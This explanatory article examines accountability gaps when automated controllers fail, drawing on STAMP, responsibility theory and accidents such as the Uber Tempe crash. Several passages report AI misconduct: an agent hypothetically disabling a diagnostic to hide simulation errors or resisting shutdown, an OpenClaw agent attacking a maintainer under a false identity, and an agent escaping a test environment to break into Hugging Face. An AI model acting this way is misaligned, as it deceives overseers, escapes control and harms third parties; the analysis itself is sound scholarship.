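# Accountability gaps when automated controllers fail in safety-critical systems

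## What do accountability and responsibility mean when a controller fails?

Automated controllers steer cars, hold aircraft on course, help run hospital equipment and keep chemical reactors within their temperature limits. In engineering, a controller is a person, team or program that uses feedback about the state of a process to issue commands that keep it within limits. When an automated controller fails, people may die and equipment may break, and investigators ask who decided what, and why. An accountability gap exists when the organisation that runs the system cannot tell them. Safety engineers, philosophers and lawyers have all worked on this problem, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict.

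In a hypothetical case, a company makes resin in a reactor that heats up as the reaction proceeds, and a program opens a valve to let in cooling water. One night the temperature climbs, two sensors disagree, and the program keeps the valve shut. The vessel overheats, its wall buckles, and production stops for three months. Nobody is nearby, so no one is hurt. In the morning the plant manager asks who approved the version of the program that was running. Nine days earlier, an automated pipeline had retrained the program on recent operating data, run a set of tests and installed the result. The control engineer assumed that the supplier reviewed new versions, but under the supplier's contract that is the plant's job. The approval record lists only a software account that isn't assigned to any person.

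### The control loop and STAMP

Engineers would draw the valve program as one part of a control loop. The program is the controller, and its command to open or shut the valve is a control action. The reactor and its cooling circuit are the controlled process. The controller uses temperature readings as feedback to update its process model, which represents the current state of the process. This model is a set of stored values in a program and a mental model in a human operator. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, warn that a process model can be wrong, for instance by showing an aircraft as descending while it climbs, and that the resulting commands can be unsafe even though they follow correctly from the model.

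NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander even though no component had failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the sequence. The legs deployed during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within the design specification, and sent a momentary signal to the computer. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as its specification required. The craft was still about 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

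Older accident models do not fit such a case well, because they describe an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank, the weakened metal bursting, and the fragments injuring someone. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to control a system within safe limits. This definition covers accidents caused by broken parts as well as accidents in which every part met its specification but the combination was unsafe.

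STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control, so it puts managers and regulators in the same diagram as software. Whoever constrains a program that operates a valve is a controller too. The control engineer configures the program and receives its status reports. The plant manager sets procedures and receives reports from the engineer, and a regulator issues rules and receives incident reports from the company. Higher boxes in the diagram have more authority, and most boxes both control something and are controlled. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, aircraft automation controls the physical systems below it, and the flight crew controls the automation. Leveson and Thomas also count regulation, insurance, the courts and company culture as means of control.

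The handbook gives an example from the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals in a certified flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight nose-down dip that a pilot feels as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that feedback pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Punishing the pilots, retraining them or buying stronger pedals would have left the software fault in place. An inquiry into which pilot broke the pedals would have identified the right person without fixing the problem.

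Thomas lists four conditions for controlling anything, drawn from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. These conditions apply to approving software as much as to controlling a valve. Someone at the resin plant needed the goal of keeping unsafe versions out, the power to block one, access to the test results, and some understanding of what the tests would miss. Nobody had all four. On a STAMP diagram, the arrow for "approve new version" would have no person or team at its upper end. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can itself expose flaws like this, such as a body that receives feedback it has no power to act on. They also caution that the diagram does not assume controllers are obeyed. It shows who is supposed to control whom, and an investigator still has to find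 out what people did.

The same handbook defines two terms that any hazard analysis relies on. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, and the handbook's examples range from death and property damage to loss of reputation. The buckled vessel is a loss. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, such as a reactor above its safe temperature. A hazard doesn't always cause a loss, because the outcome also depends on conditions that engineers don't control. If a plant releases toxic gas, the wind may carry it towards the town or away from it. People at the plant can control the release but not the wind, so the analysis concentrates on the release. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a given context. Withholding a command that the process needs also counts as an unsafe control action. Analysts use STPA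 (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis based on STAMP, to look for such actions before an accident.

### Four senses of responsibility

A control diagram does not settle who is responsible for the vessel, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew up a well-known list of these meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, adapts that list for systems that contain machine learning.

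| Sense | Meaning | Who might bear it at the resin plant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault | The valve program; the people who built the pipeline |
| Role | The duties that come with a position | The control engineer, if the job includes reviewing new versions |
| Legal | Exposure to compensation, orders or punishment | The company or the supplier, depending on contract and statute |
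| Moral | Authorship of an outcome, with blame for anyone who fell short of a duty | A manager who knew that nobody reviewed new versions and let it go on |

The York group made three changes to Hart's classification of responsibility. They put causal responsibility first, as the most general sense. They split moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome and deserving blame for it. They also dropped "capacity-responsibility", the possession of understanding and self-control, because they assume the people concerned have it.

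Under their test, something is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for that outcome. At the plant, a running reaction, a shut valve and the absence of anyone to open it by hand were enough to overheat the vessel. Without the shut valve, the other conditions would not have been enough, so the program's withheld command was a cause, as were many other things. Investigators can use the test without arguing about which cause was the main one, an argument they seldom win.

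A person is the moral author of a failure only if they were a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, and were in a position to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The control engineer who believed that the supplier reviewed new versions may well have been in no position to foresee the consequences. Whether that excuses the engineer depends on how reasonable the belief was.

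Porter and colleagues stress that each of these links is necessary but never sufficient, so neither causing harm nor holding the relevant job makes someone liable or blameworthy by itself. They are responding to a habit in safety work of avoiding the word "cause". NHS England, for example, advises its patient safety investigators against using it because people associate it with blame. The response is logically sound, but a nurse being interviewed may still hear the word as an accusation. The scheme also fits some areas of law better than others. Negligence requires that the defendant's breach caused the harm, whereas vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, whatever the employer did.

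Role responsibility is the kind that an organisation can assign in advance, and Porter and colleagues give criteria for assigning it well. The duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to take over an automated vehicle instantly is not achievable. At the resin plant, the duty was unclear because two organisations each had reason to think it belonged to the other.

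On the York account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it has no legal or moral duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act other than it does. Companies can bear all four kinds of responsibility. When neither the AI system nor any human meets the conditions for moral responsibility, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

### Answerability and just culture

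The York researchers later revised their treatment of the moral sense of responsibility. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues report, from their own experience and from talking to practitioners, that praise and blame can be too condemnatory a basis for safety engineering. Every safety-critical system carries some residual risk, so a team can reduce risk as far as possible and still see an accident, and it may then be unfair to blame them. The group therefore bases moral responsibility on answerability. A person is answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it, and any praise or blame then depends on the reasons they give.

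This means asking for an explanation before deciding whether anyone is to blame. It is reasonable to ask the engineer who designed the valve logic why the valve should stay shut when two sensors disagree. The engineer might explain that a false reading had once flooded a reactor with water at a dangerous moment, and that keeping the valve shut was the best choice on the evidence available at the time. If so, the engineer has answered fully and deserves no blame, and the plant's operators have learned something about its sensors. Looking for culprits first would have given the engineer a reason to say as little as possible.

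Safety professionals use the term "just culture" for an arrangement in which people can report incidents and concerns without fear of blame. In European aviation law, Regulation 376/2014 protects front-line staff from punishment for acts and decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. According to the Luxembourg government's guidance in *Just Culture Body*, outside those exceptions an employer may not sanction staff or contractors for reporting a safety event, or sanction anyone mentioned in a report. Anyone who suspects a breach can take it to a dedicated body. According to the Luxembourg government's *Just Culture* page, nobody may use information from safety reports to apportion blame or liability. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation, it singled out the just-culture provisions as difficult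 to implement.

### Accountability to a forum

Answerability identifies the person to ask, but not who may ask or what happens if the answer is poor. To address these questions, recent writing on AI often draws on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, an auditor or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

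Under this definition, publishing documents is not enough, because transparency alone does not guarantee that a particular body will examine them. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely passing on information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the stricter view that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", and cites Magna Carta as an example, which in 1215 gave twenty-five barons the right to enforce the king's promises with armed force. Under *LAAF (2026)*, a framework for applications of language models, accountability exists only if all five elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process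 and implications.

A just culture deliberately removes some consequences, but this conflicts with accountability less than it seems to. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. A company can promise its control engineer immunity for an honest report and still owe the regulator an explanation and face a fine or a lost permit. The problem arises when the organisation claims the protection meant for its staff and answers to no one.

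The competing uses of "accountability" cause confusion. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can hold officials to account. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. The mechanism is the useful sense for controller failures because an investigator can check whether it exists. Checking may take several passes, since a system can have more than one forum. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems (2025)* distinguishes the principal, who delegates a task, from the agent, who carries it out, and the forum, which asks for justification, and it finds forums at several levels of a healthcare system.

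An organisation can lose accountability without any accident. Suppose an operator at the resin plant had opened the valve by hand in time to save the vessel, and an inspector who heard of the near miss had asked who approved the new version. The company would have had the same useless record and the same two parties blaming each other. The damage to the vessel only made people ask sooner. Loss of organisational accountability means that the organisation cannot show who made or authorised a decision, explain it, and have someone answer for it.

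AI companies' public documents show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the control structure of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks and legislation. These sources named no one to carry out four control actions: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. They named a controller with authority to widen a deployment but none with authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that people with these roles may exist inside the companies. If they do, a chief executive can hold them to account but an outsider cannot, so accountability to one forum does not imply accountability to another.

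*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines a starker case, in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for autonomous AI agents, attacked the maintainer of a software project after its proposed code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone does not make someone a director; an institution must confer the position on someone able to fill it. Nobody could question the operator, and the agent could not be accountable in the operator's place.

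### Decision controllers and training controllers

The resin plant had two automated controllers. The valve program is a decision controller, which chooses actions while the system is operating, as an automated driving system does. The pipeline is a training controller, an automated process that sets, adjusts or approves the training of another controller. The control loop describes both. For the pipeline, the controlled process is the valve program's training. Its control actions include selecting data and releasing a version, its feedback consists of test scores, and its process model is what those scores imply about how the program will behave in the plant. STAMP can describe training controllers without modification. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA (2025)* already lists people, teams, computer programs and agents built on language models as possible controllers.

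The difference matters for accountability because the two leave different evidence. A log of temperatures and commands can show why the valve stayed shut that night, but not why a program that behaved that way was running. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control (2025)* notes that an AI may operate exactly as its training shaped it and still lead to a hazard. In that case, the decision worth questioning came nine days before the accident, when the pipeline released the new version based on its test scores. The pipeline cannot justify that release, so the plant manager needs to find the person at the company or the supplier who chose to let those scores trigger an installation without further review.

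## How can a controller failure leave nobody answerable?

The simplest reason the plant manager might not find that person is poor records. Even with perfect records, the manager might find that everyone involved has a good excuse, that twenty people each contributed a little, or that the staff were following a procedure whose author left years ago. Writers on automation have described each of these mechanisms, often under the same name.

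### Matthias's argument from control

In the best-known argument, *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which society could not justly hold anyone responsible. He started with ordinary machines, where the operator answers for what the machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for its flaws. The operating manual marks the boundary because it describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

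Matthias then relies on four premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternative actions.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
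3. In a growing number of cases human supervision cannot make up for this, because the machine has better information than the supervisor, reacts too quickly, or works where no expert is available.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. These cases make up the responsibility gap, which he believes traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

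One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars. A technician on Earth steers it by radio, with a twenty-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this data to estimate how difficult new terrain will be. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle relied on data it had collected on Mars.

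The second premise rests on a survey of programming methods. An engineer can read and correct the rules in an older expert system, a program that draws conclusions from written facts and rules. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread over many numerical weights, and an engineer can only infer it by testing. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error where it operates, so errors are a normal part of its operation. Matthias imagines a learning elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but not that this passenger will be on time.

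That example also exposes a weakness in Matthias's argument. He dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing how 97% of elevators perform is no guarantee against a particular error. Yet people do answer for statistical risks. A drug company cannot say which patient will suffer a side effect, but it knows that some will, and it must justify selling the drug. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without proper warnings, but he treats this as a different question. It may well be the main question for an organisation that has to explain itself after an accident. His argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning in use. The valve program at the resin plant stayed fixed between releases, so somebody could have tested the version that failed.

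Nearly twenty years later, Matthias shifted his emphasis, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### One crash and three gaps

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) separates them into a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the normal conditions for moral blame, and a liability gap, in which the injured person bears the loss because nobody is liable to pay. It also identifies a problem that begins earlier, in design, a semantic gap between what designers intend and what they manage to specify.

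They traced all three gaps to the same root causes. The system and its operating environment are both complex and unpredictable, and people have handed the system decisions they used to make themselves.

A hypothetical crash shows how these causes work. An automated taxi with no backup driver is crossing a city. In one video frame, its software gives an 83% probability that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which would look the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Burton and colleagues use these figures to illustrate how machine learning can behave. Suppose the shape is a pedestrian and the taxi hits her without slowing down.

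The designers intended the taxi to avoid people, but they could not write down everything that a person in a street might look like, so they trained a network on examples. The semantic gap remains, because they then have to show that what the network learned matches what they meant. Removing the driver makes the task larger. A human driver will cross a solid line to get round an obstacle if the road is clear, but for the taxi somebody has to specify in advance when that is acceptable. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have always struggled to make specifications match intentions. The problem also arises without machine learning, as with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software did what its specification required.

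Whether anyone deserves blame for the crash depends on two conditions that go back to Aristotle. The action must reflect the person's intentions (the control condition), and the person must have understood the action and its likely consequences (the epistemic condition). Nobody at the manufacturer meant the taxi to treat a woman as a road sign, and nobody may be able to explain afterwards why it did. But Burton and colleagues add that negligent ignorance is no excuse. If the engineers had seen the probabilities jump between frames during testing and released the software anyway, they could not easily claim that there was a responsibility gap.

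A liability gap appears when a driverless taxi replaces an employed driver. Under English law, a taxi firm is vicariously liable if a driver it employs carelessly hits a pedestrian. But that liability depends on somebody having committed a civil wrong, and software cannot commit one. The pedestrian would have to show that the firm was careless in choosing or maintaining the taxi, which is difficult if it followed the manufacturer's guidance. A claim against the manufacturer is also difficult, particularly where the dangerous behaviour developed after the sale. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 closed this gap for automated cars by making the insurer liable, but it does not cover people injured by other autonomous systems.

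So the gaps share causes but can close separately. The insurer's payment would compensate the woman without making anyone blameworthy or improving the specification.

Keeping a person in charge narrows the responsibility and liability gaps but does not remove them. Burton and colleagues also examined AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to place each patient in one of 750 states. The doctor decides whether to follow its advice, but a busy doctor may stop questioning it. If relying on the program was reasonable, the doctor was not negligent, even if a colleague who gave the same advice would have been.

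### Four things that can go missing

The taxi firm might give a full account of its decisions and still be unable to name anyone who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) allow for this in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, where they hold that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, and that there are at least three others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
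|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone able to explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient what a diagnosis was based on |
| Public accountability | A public body able to explain its actions to a forum | A welfare agency whose contractor will not disclose why its software went wrong |
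| Active responsibility | Someone aware of a duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager who sees only the technical benefits of a product |

The culpability gap affects more than punishment. People who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation and have no proper target for their anger.

The moral accountability gap arises when people cannot answer ordinary "why" questions about a system's output. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program may be unable to explain its reasoning to a patient, and the engineers who built it may be unable to as well. This is partly because the technology is opaque, but companies also keep workable explanations secret to protect their products. The gap is close to a loss of answerability in the York group's sense, and it can exist whether or not the diagnosis was right.

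The public accountability gap arises partly because software has changed how government offices work. Caseworkers used to meet claimants and had considerable discretion. Much of that discretion has moved to data analysts and to the programmers who translate the law into code. Claimants never meet these people, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems in which contractors could not or would not explain the mistakes. They use the term "public accountability gap" only for public bodies, but a private chemical company also owes explanations to its regulator, and outsourcing can leave it just as unable to give them.

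Active responsibility concerns the future, while the other kinds concern the past. It can fail because people do not know that a duty is theirs. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that customers benefit from a product and that limiting its harms is somebody else's job. It can also fail because people know their duty but cannot carry it out. Soldiers may know that they must use an AI-based weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the capacity to resist pressure from superiors.

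At the resin plant, this gap existed before the accident. The control engineer did not know that reviewing new versions was part of the job. When the vessel buckled, that ignorance was the engineer's excuse. The gap in active responsibility may therefore have produced a gap in culpability.

### Many hands

In a large organisation, so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual has the knowledge and control that blame requires. Political theorists called this "the problem of many hands" long before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980, and Bovens later developed it.

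Suppose a fuller investigation at the resin plant finds the following. An analyst chose the weeks of operating data for retraining, and none of them included a night when the sensors disagreed. A tester wrote tests that covered the situations in the data. A lawyer took the clause on software reviews from an older contract. A manager approved automatic installation, assuming the tests were thorough. None of the four is lying or hiding, and all of them were causes of the accident under the York group's test. Yet each choice looks reasonable if the others did what they were supposed to do.

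Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and corporations can leave nobody answerable even without AI. Their automated-driving example shows how AI increases the number of parties involved. A carmaker supplies the automated driving system, a second company its digital components, and a third the machine learning. Other drivers supply data, and separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes another version in assistants built on generative AI, called "proxy gaps", in which a program acts on a user's behalf but with enough independence to weaken the user's knowledge and control.

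Dividing the blame does not always help. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow a comparison with pollution, where it would make little sense to hold each person legally liable for a tiny contribution. Others may still criticise polluters, and governments can still pass rules that reduce total pollution. Similarly, a company may have to answer as a whole for what its employees did together.

### Accountability sinks

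An organisation can also leave nobody responsible for a decision even when very few people are involved. The economist Dan Davies calls the systems that cause this "accountability sinks". The publisher's summary of his book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), describes them as delegating decisions to a complex rule book or set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake.

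Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the everyday example of a hotel company executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later, a guest arrives and the room is not ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done. Davies holds that an accountability sink has to "break a link" by preventing the response of the people affected from changing how the system operates.

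In control-loop terms, the executive issues commands without receiving feedback. The same missing feedback can make accidents more likely, which is why STAMP analysts look for it, and let decision-makers escape complaints, which is why it interests Davies. It also distinguishes an accountability sink from the problem of many hands, because the hotel has one clear decision-maker but nobody with a grievance can reach that person.

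Someone still wrote the procedure, and someone usually has the power to suspend it. The resin company's rule was to install any version that passed its tests. If the company could say who adopted the rule, why, and who reviews it, the rule would not be a sink, even if it ran automatically. Following a procedure becomes a way to evade responsibility when that information is missing, or when the people who have it never hear about the results. Automation makes this easier to overlook because it removes the clerk who might eventually object after applying a bad rule all day.

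### Accountability asymmetry

The mechanisms described so far come to light after a failure. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), by DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, focuses on the moment before an AI agent acts. It covers agents that operate scientific computing systems.

One such agent is assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could add artificial damping to the calculation, accept less precise answers, or switch off the diagnostic that shows a conserved quantity drifting. Any of these might let the simulation finish but also hide errors in the physics. A scientist could take the same shortcut, but knows that colleagues may find out and that the scientist could then lose their reputation or access to the machine. Knowing this influences the scientist's choice.

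The agent has no career or professional standing to lose. After an incident, engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the sanctions fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

Better foresight would not remove the problem. An agent whose developers rewarded it for finishing jobs may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will conceal an error and choose that tolerance anyway. Giving an agent something to lose may also be unwise, since a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. DeBardeleben accepts that companies should be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives a company reasons to be careful, but it prevents a bad action only if the company responds by setting up controls that operate beforehand, such as independent approval of risky changes.

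DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how far expected consequences improve human operators' conduct. DeBardeleben concedes that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. Although it also seems to conflict with just culture, a just culture does not protect gross negligence or wilful violations, and knowingly disabling a check would probably count as one or the other. A just culture also keeps peer judgement and later review, which are part of the pressure DeBardeleben describes.

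Automated controllers, unlike human operators, have no careers to lose when something fails. This was already true of thermostats and autopilots, but it matters more as organisations give machines the discretion they used to reserve for people with something to lose. The difference doesn't by itself leave nobody answerable for a failure, because the laboratory can still explain why it deployed the agent. It does remove the safeguard of an operator who fears the consequences of failure, and the organisation can replace that safeguard only if it notices the loss.

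### Is the gap real?

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a handbook chapter, sorts the literature into authors who doubt that automation creates responsibility gaps, authors who accept that the gaps exist but see little cause for concern, and authors who find them worrying. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different gaps in mind.

**Accountability gaps are older than AI.** Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, take the same view of AI. They argue that if a technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible, it is not a moral problem that some accidents have no culprit. Matthias's own example of the remotely controlled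 vehicle supports them, since nobody was responsible for that loss even though the vehicle did not learn.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller assume a settled standard of reasonable care. Engineers have such a standard for bridges, but the one for learning systems is still disputed. If engineers alone set the standard, they may conclude in good faith that nobody in their profession did anything wrong. For this reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely solely on professional opinion.

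Even if Simpson and Müller are right, their argument applies only to the culpability gap. After a bridge collapses, the engineers can produce their calculations and explain them to an inquiry, but the doctor with the opaque diagnostic program cannot do the same for its diagnosis. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude. That helps explain why the two sides talk past each other, since a person can owe an explanation without being a fair target for resentment.

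One objection to the idea of accountability gaps is that someone always chose to deploy the machine. If investigators can always trace a harm back to such a choice, there are no gaps. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) illustrate the objection with drunk driving, without taking a side. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink.

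An incident in July 2026 fits this view. During an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody had directed each step, but as DeBardeleben points out, OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Saying that the agent "went rogue" would draw attention away from those decisions.

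Drivers know what alcohol does, so the comparison with drunk driving works less well when the people who deployed a system had good reason to think it safe. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept the tracing argument for a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon, and for a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They find it more doubtful for developers, who have less say in such decisions. The objection therefore shrinks the culpability gap, mainly by removing reckless and negligent deployments from it. It only partly addresses the public accountability gap, since an agency may be able to explain why it bought a program but not why the program refused a particular claim. It does not change the doctor's moral accountability gap. For active responsibility, showing that someone had a duty to deploy with care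 does not show that they knew of the duty or could fulfil it.

Even when someone did make a choice, accountability requires an organisation to show who it was, which can be difficult in practice. Somebody at the resin company or its supplier decided that test scores alone should trigger an installation, but nobody can name that person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Someone chose to deploy that agent, but nobody is left to question about the decision.

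A responsibility gap can occur without a loss of organisational accountability, and vice versa. A company may find that no employee deserves blame, yet explain every decision, name who authorised it and accept the regulator's penalty. Another company may have a culpable manager but never find out which manager it was. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

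**A gap can be welcome.** Mainz and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that gaps exist, and ask whether they are always bad. In their example, a government must choose between officials and an AI system to process applications for financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of errors, and each error deprives someone of money they are owed. When an official makes the error, it is also bad that a person is now responsible for a wrong.

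Acting wrongly is bad for an official in two ways. It may lead to blame, punishment and guilt. More controversially, it makes the official's life go worse even if nobody finds out. The supporting example is a parent whose daughter is in hospital after a fight with another woman. One of the two attacked wrongfully and the other defended herself, and no one will ever learn which. The parent still has reason to hope that the daughter was not the attacker. The argument covers deserved blame as well as unfair blame. It supports automation only as a way to prevent people from becoming wrongdoers, and other reasons may outweigh this one.

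A critic could reply that automation also deprives officials of the good of deciding correctly. Mainz and colleagues answer with an example of two recruiters. The first judges two applications correctly, while the second judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If a right decision were worth +10 and a wrong one −10, both would score 20, yet most people would rather be the first recruiter. The example is persuasive about prejudice but less so about honest mistakes, which make up much of an official's errors and may hardly count as wrongdoing.

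The philosopher John Danaher had earlier defended some gaps on the narrower grounds that they spare people the burden of tragic choices. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions his example of content moderators, who suffer great psychological harm while protecting other users from disturbing material.

These arguments favour only a gap in culpability. The applicant who was wrongly refused still needs an explanation and a correction, and sparing an official's conscience does not justify leaving the agency unable to provide them. A proposal by Nyholm and Lang would keep most of both benefits. Writing about opaque AI in medicine, they regard the gaps as real and serious, and suggest that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes they are not strictly to blame for. For example, a hospital's medical director could agree in advance to answer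 for a diagnostic program's errors, even without having wronged anyone.

When a culpability gap leaves no grounds for blame, an employer, a court or a grieving family may still blame somebody. Mainz and colleagues distinguish being responsible, being fit for others to hold responsible, and actually being held responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following Danaher, warn that the gap may strengthen the wish for a scapegoat. The operator nearest the controls is an easy choice, and an operator who takes the blame for a system they could not adequately control becomes a liability sink.

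## Who answered for real accidents involving automated controllers?

Rafaela Vasquez, who supervised a self-driving test car for Uber, is probably the best-known person to have taken the blame for an accident involving an automated controller. On 18 March 2018 the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A court convicted Vasquez, but no one has been convicted over the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, or over a 2023 collision in San Francisco in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian along the road. In all three cases, investigators found that earlier decisions by engineers or managers had contributed to the harm.

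### The Uber test car in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

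The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for objects of that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. When it changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

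| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
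| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared.

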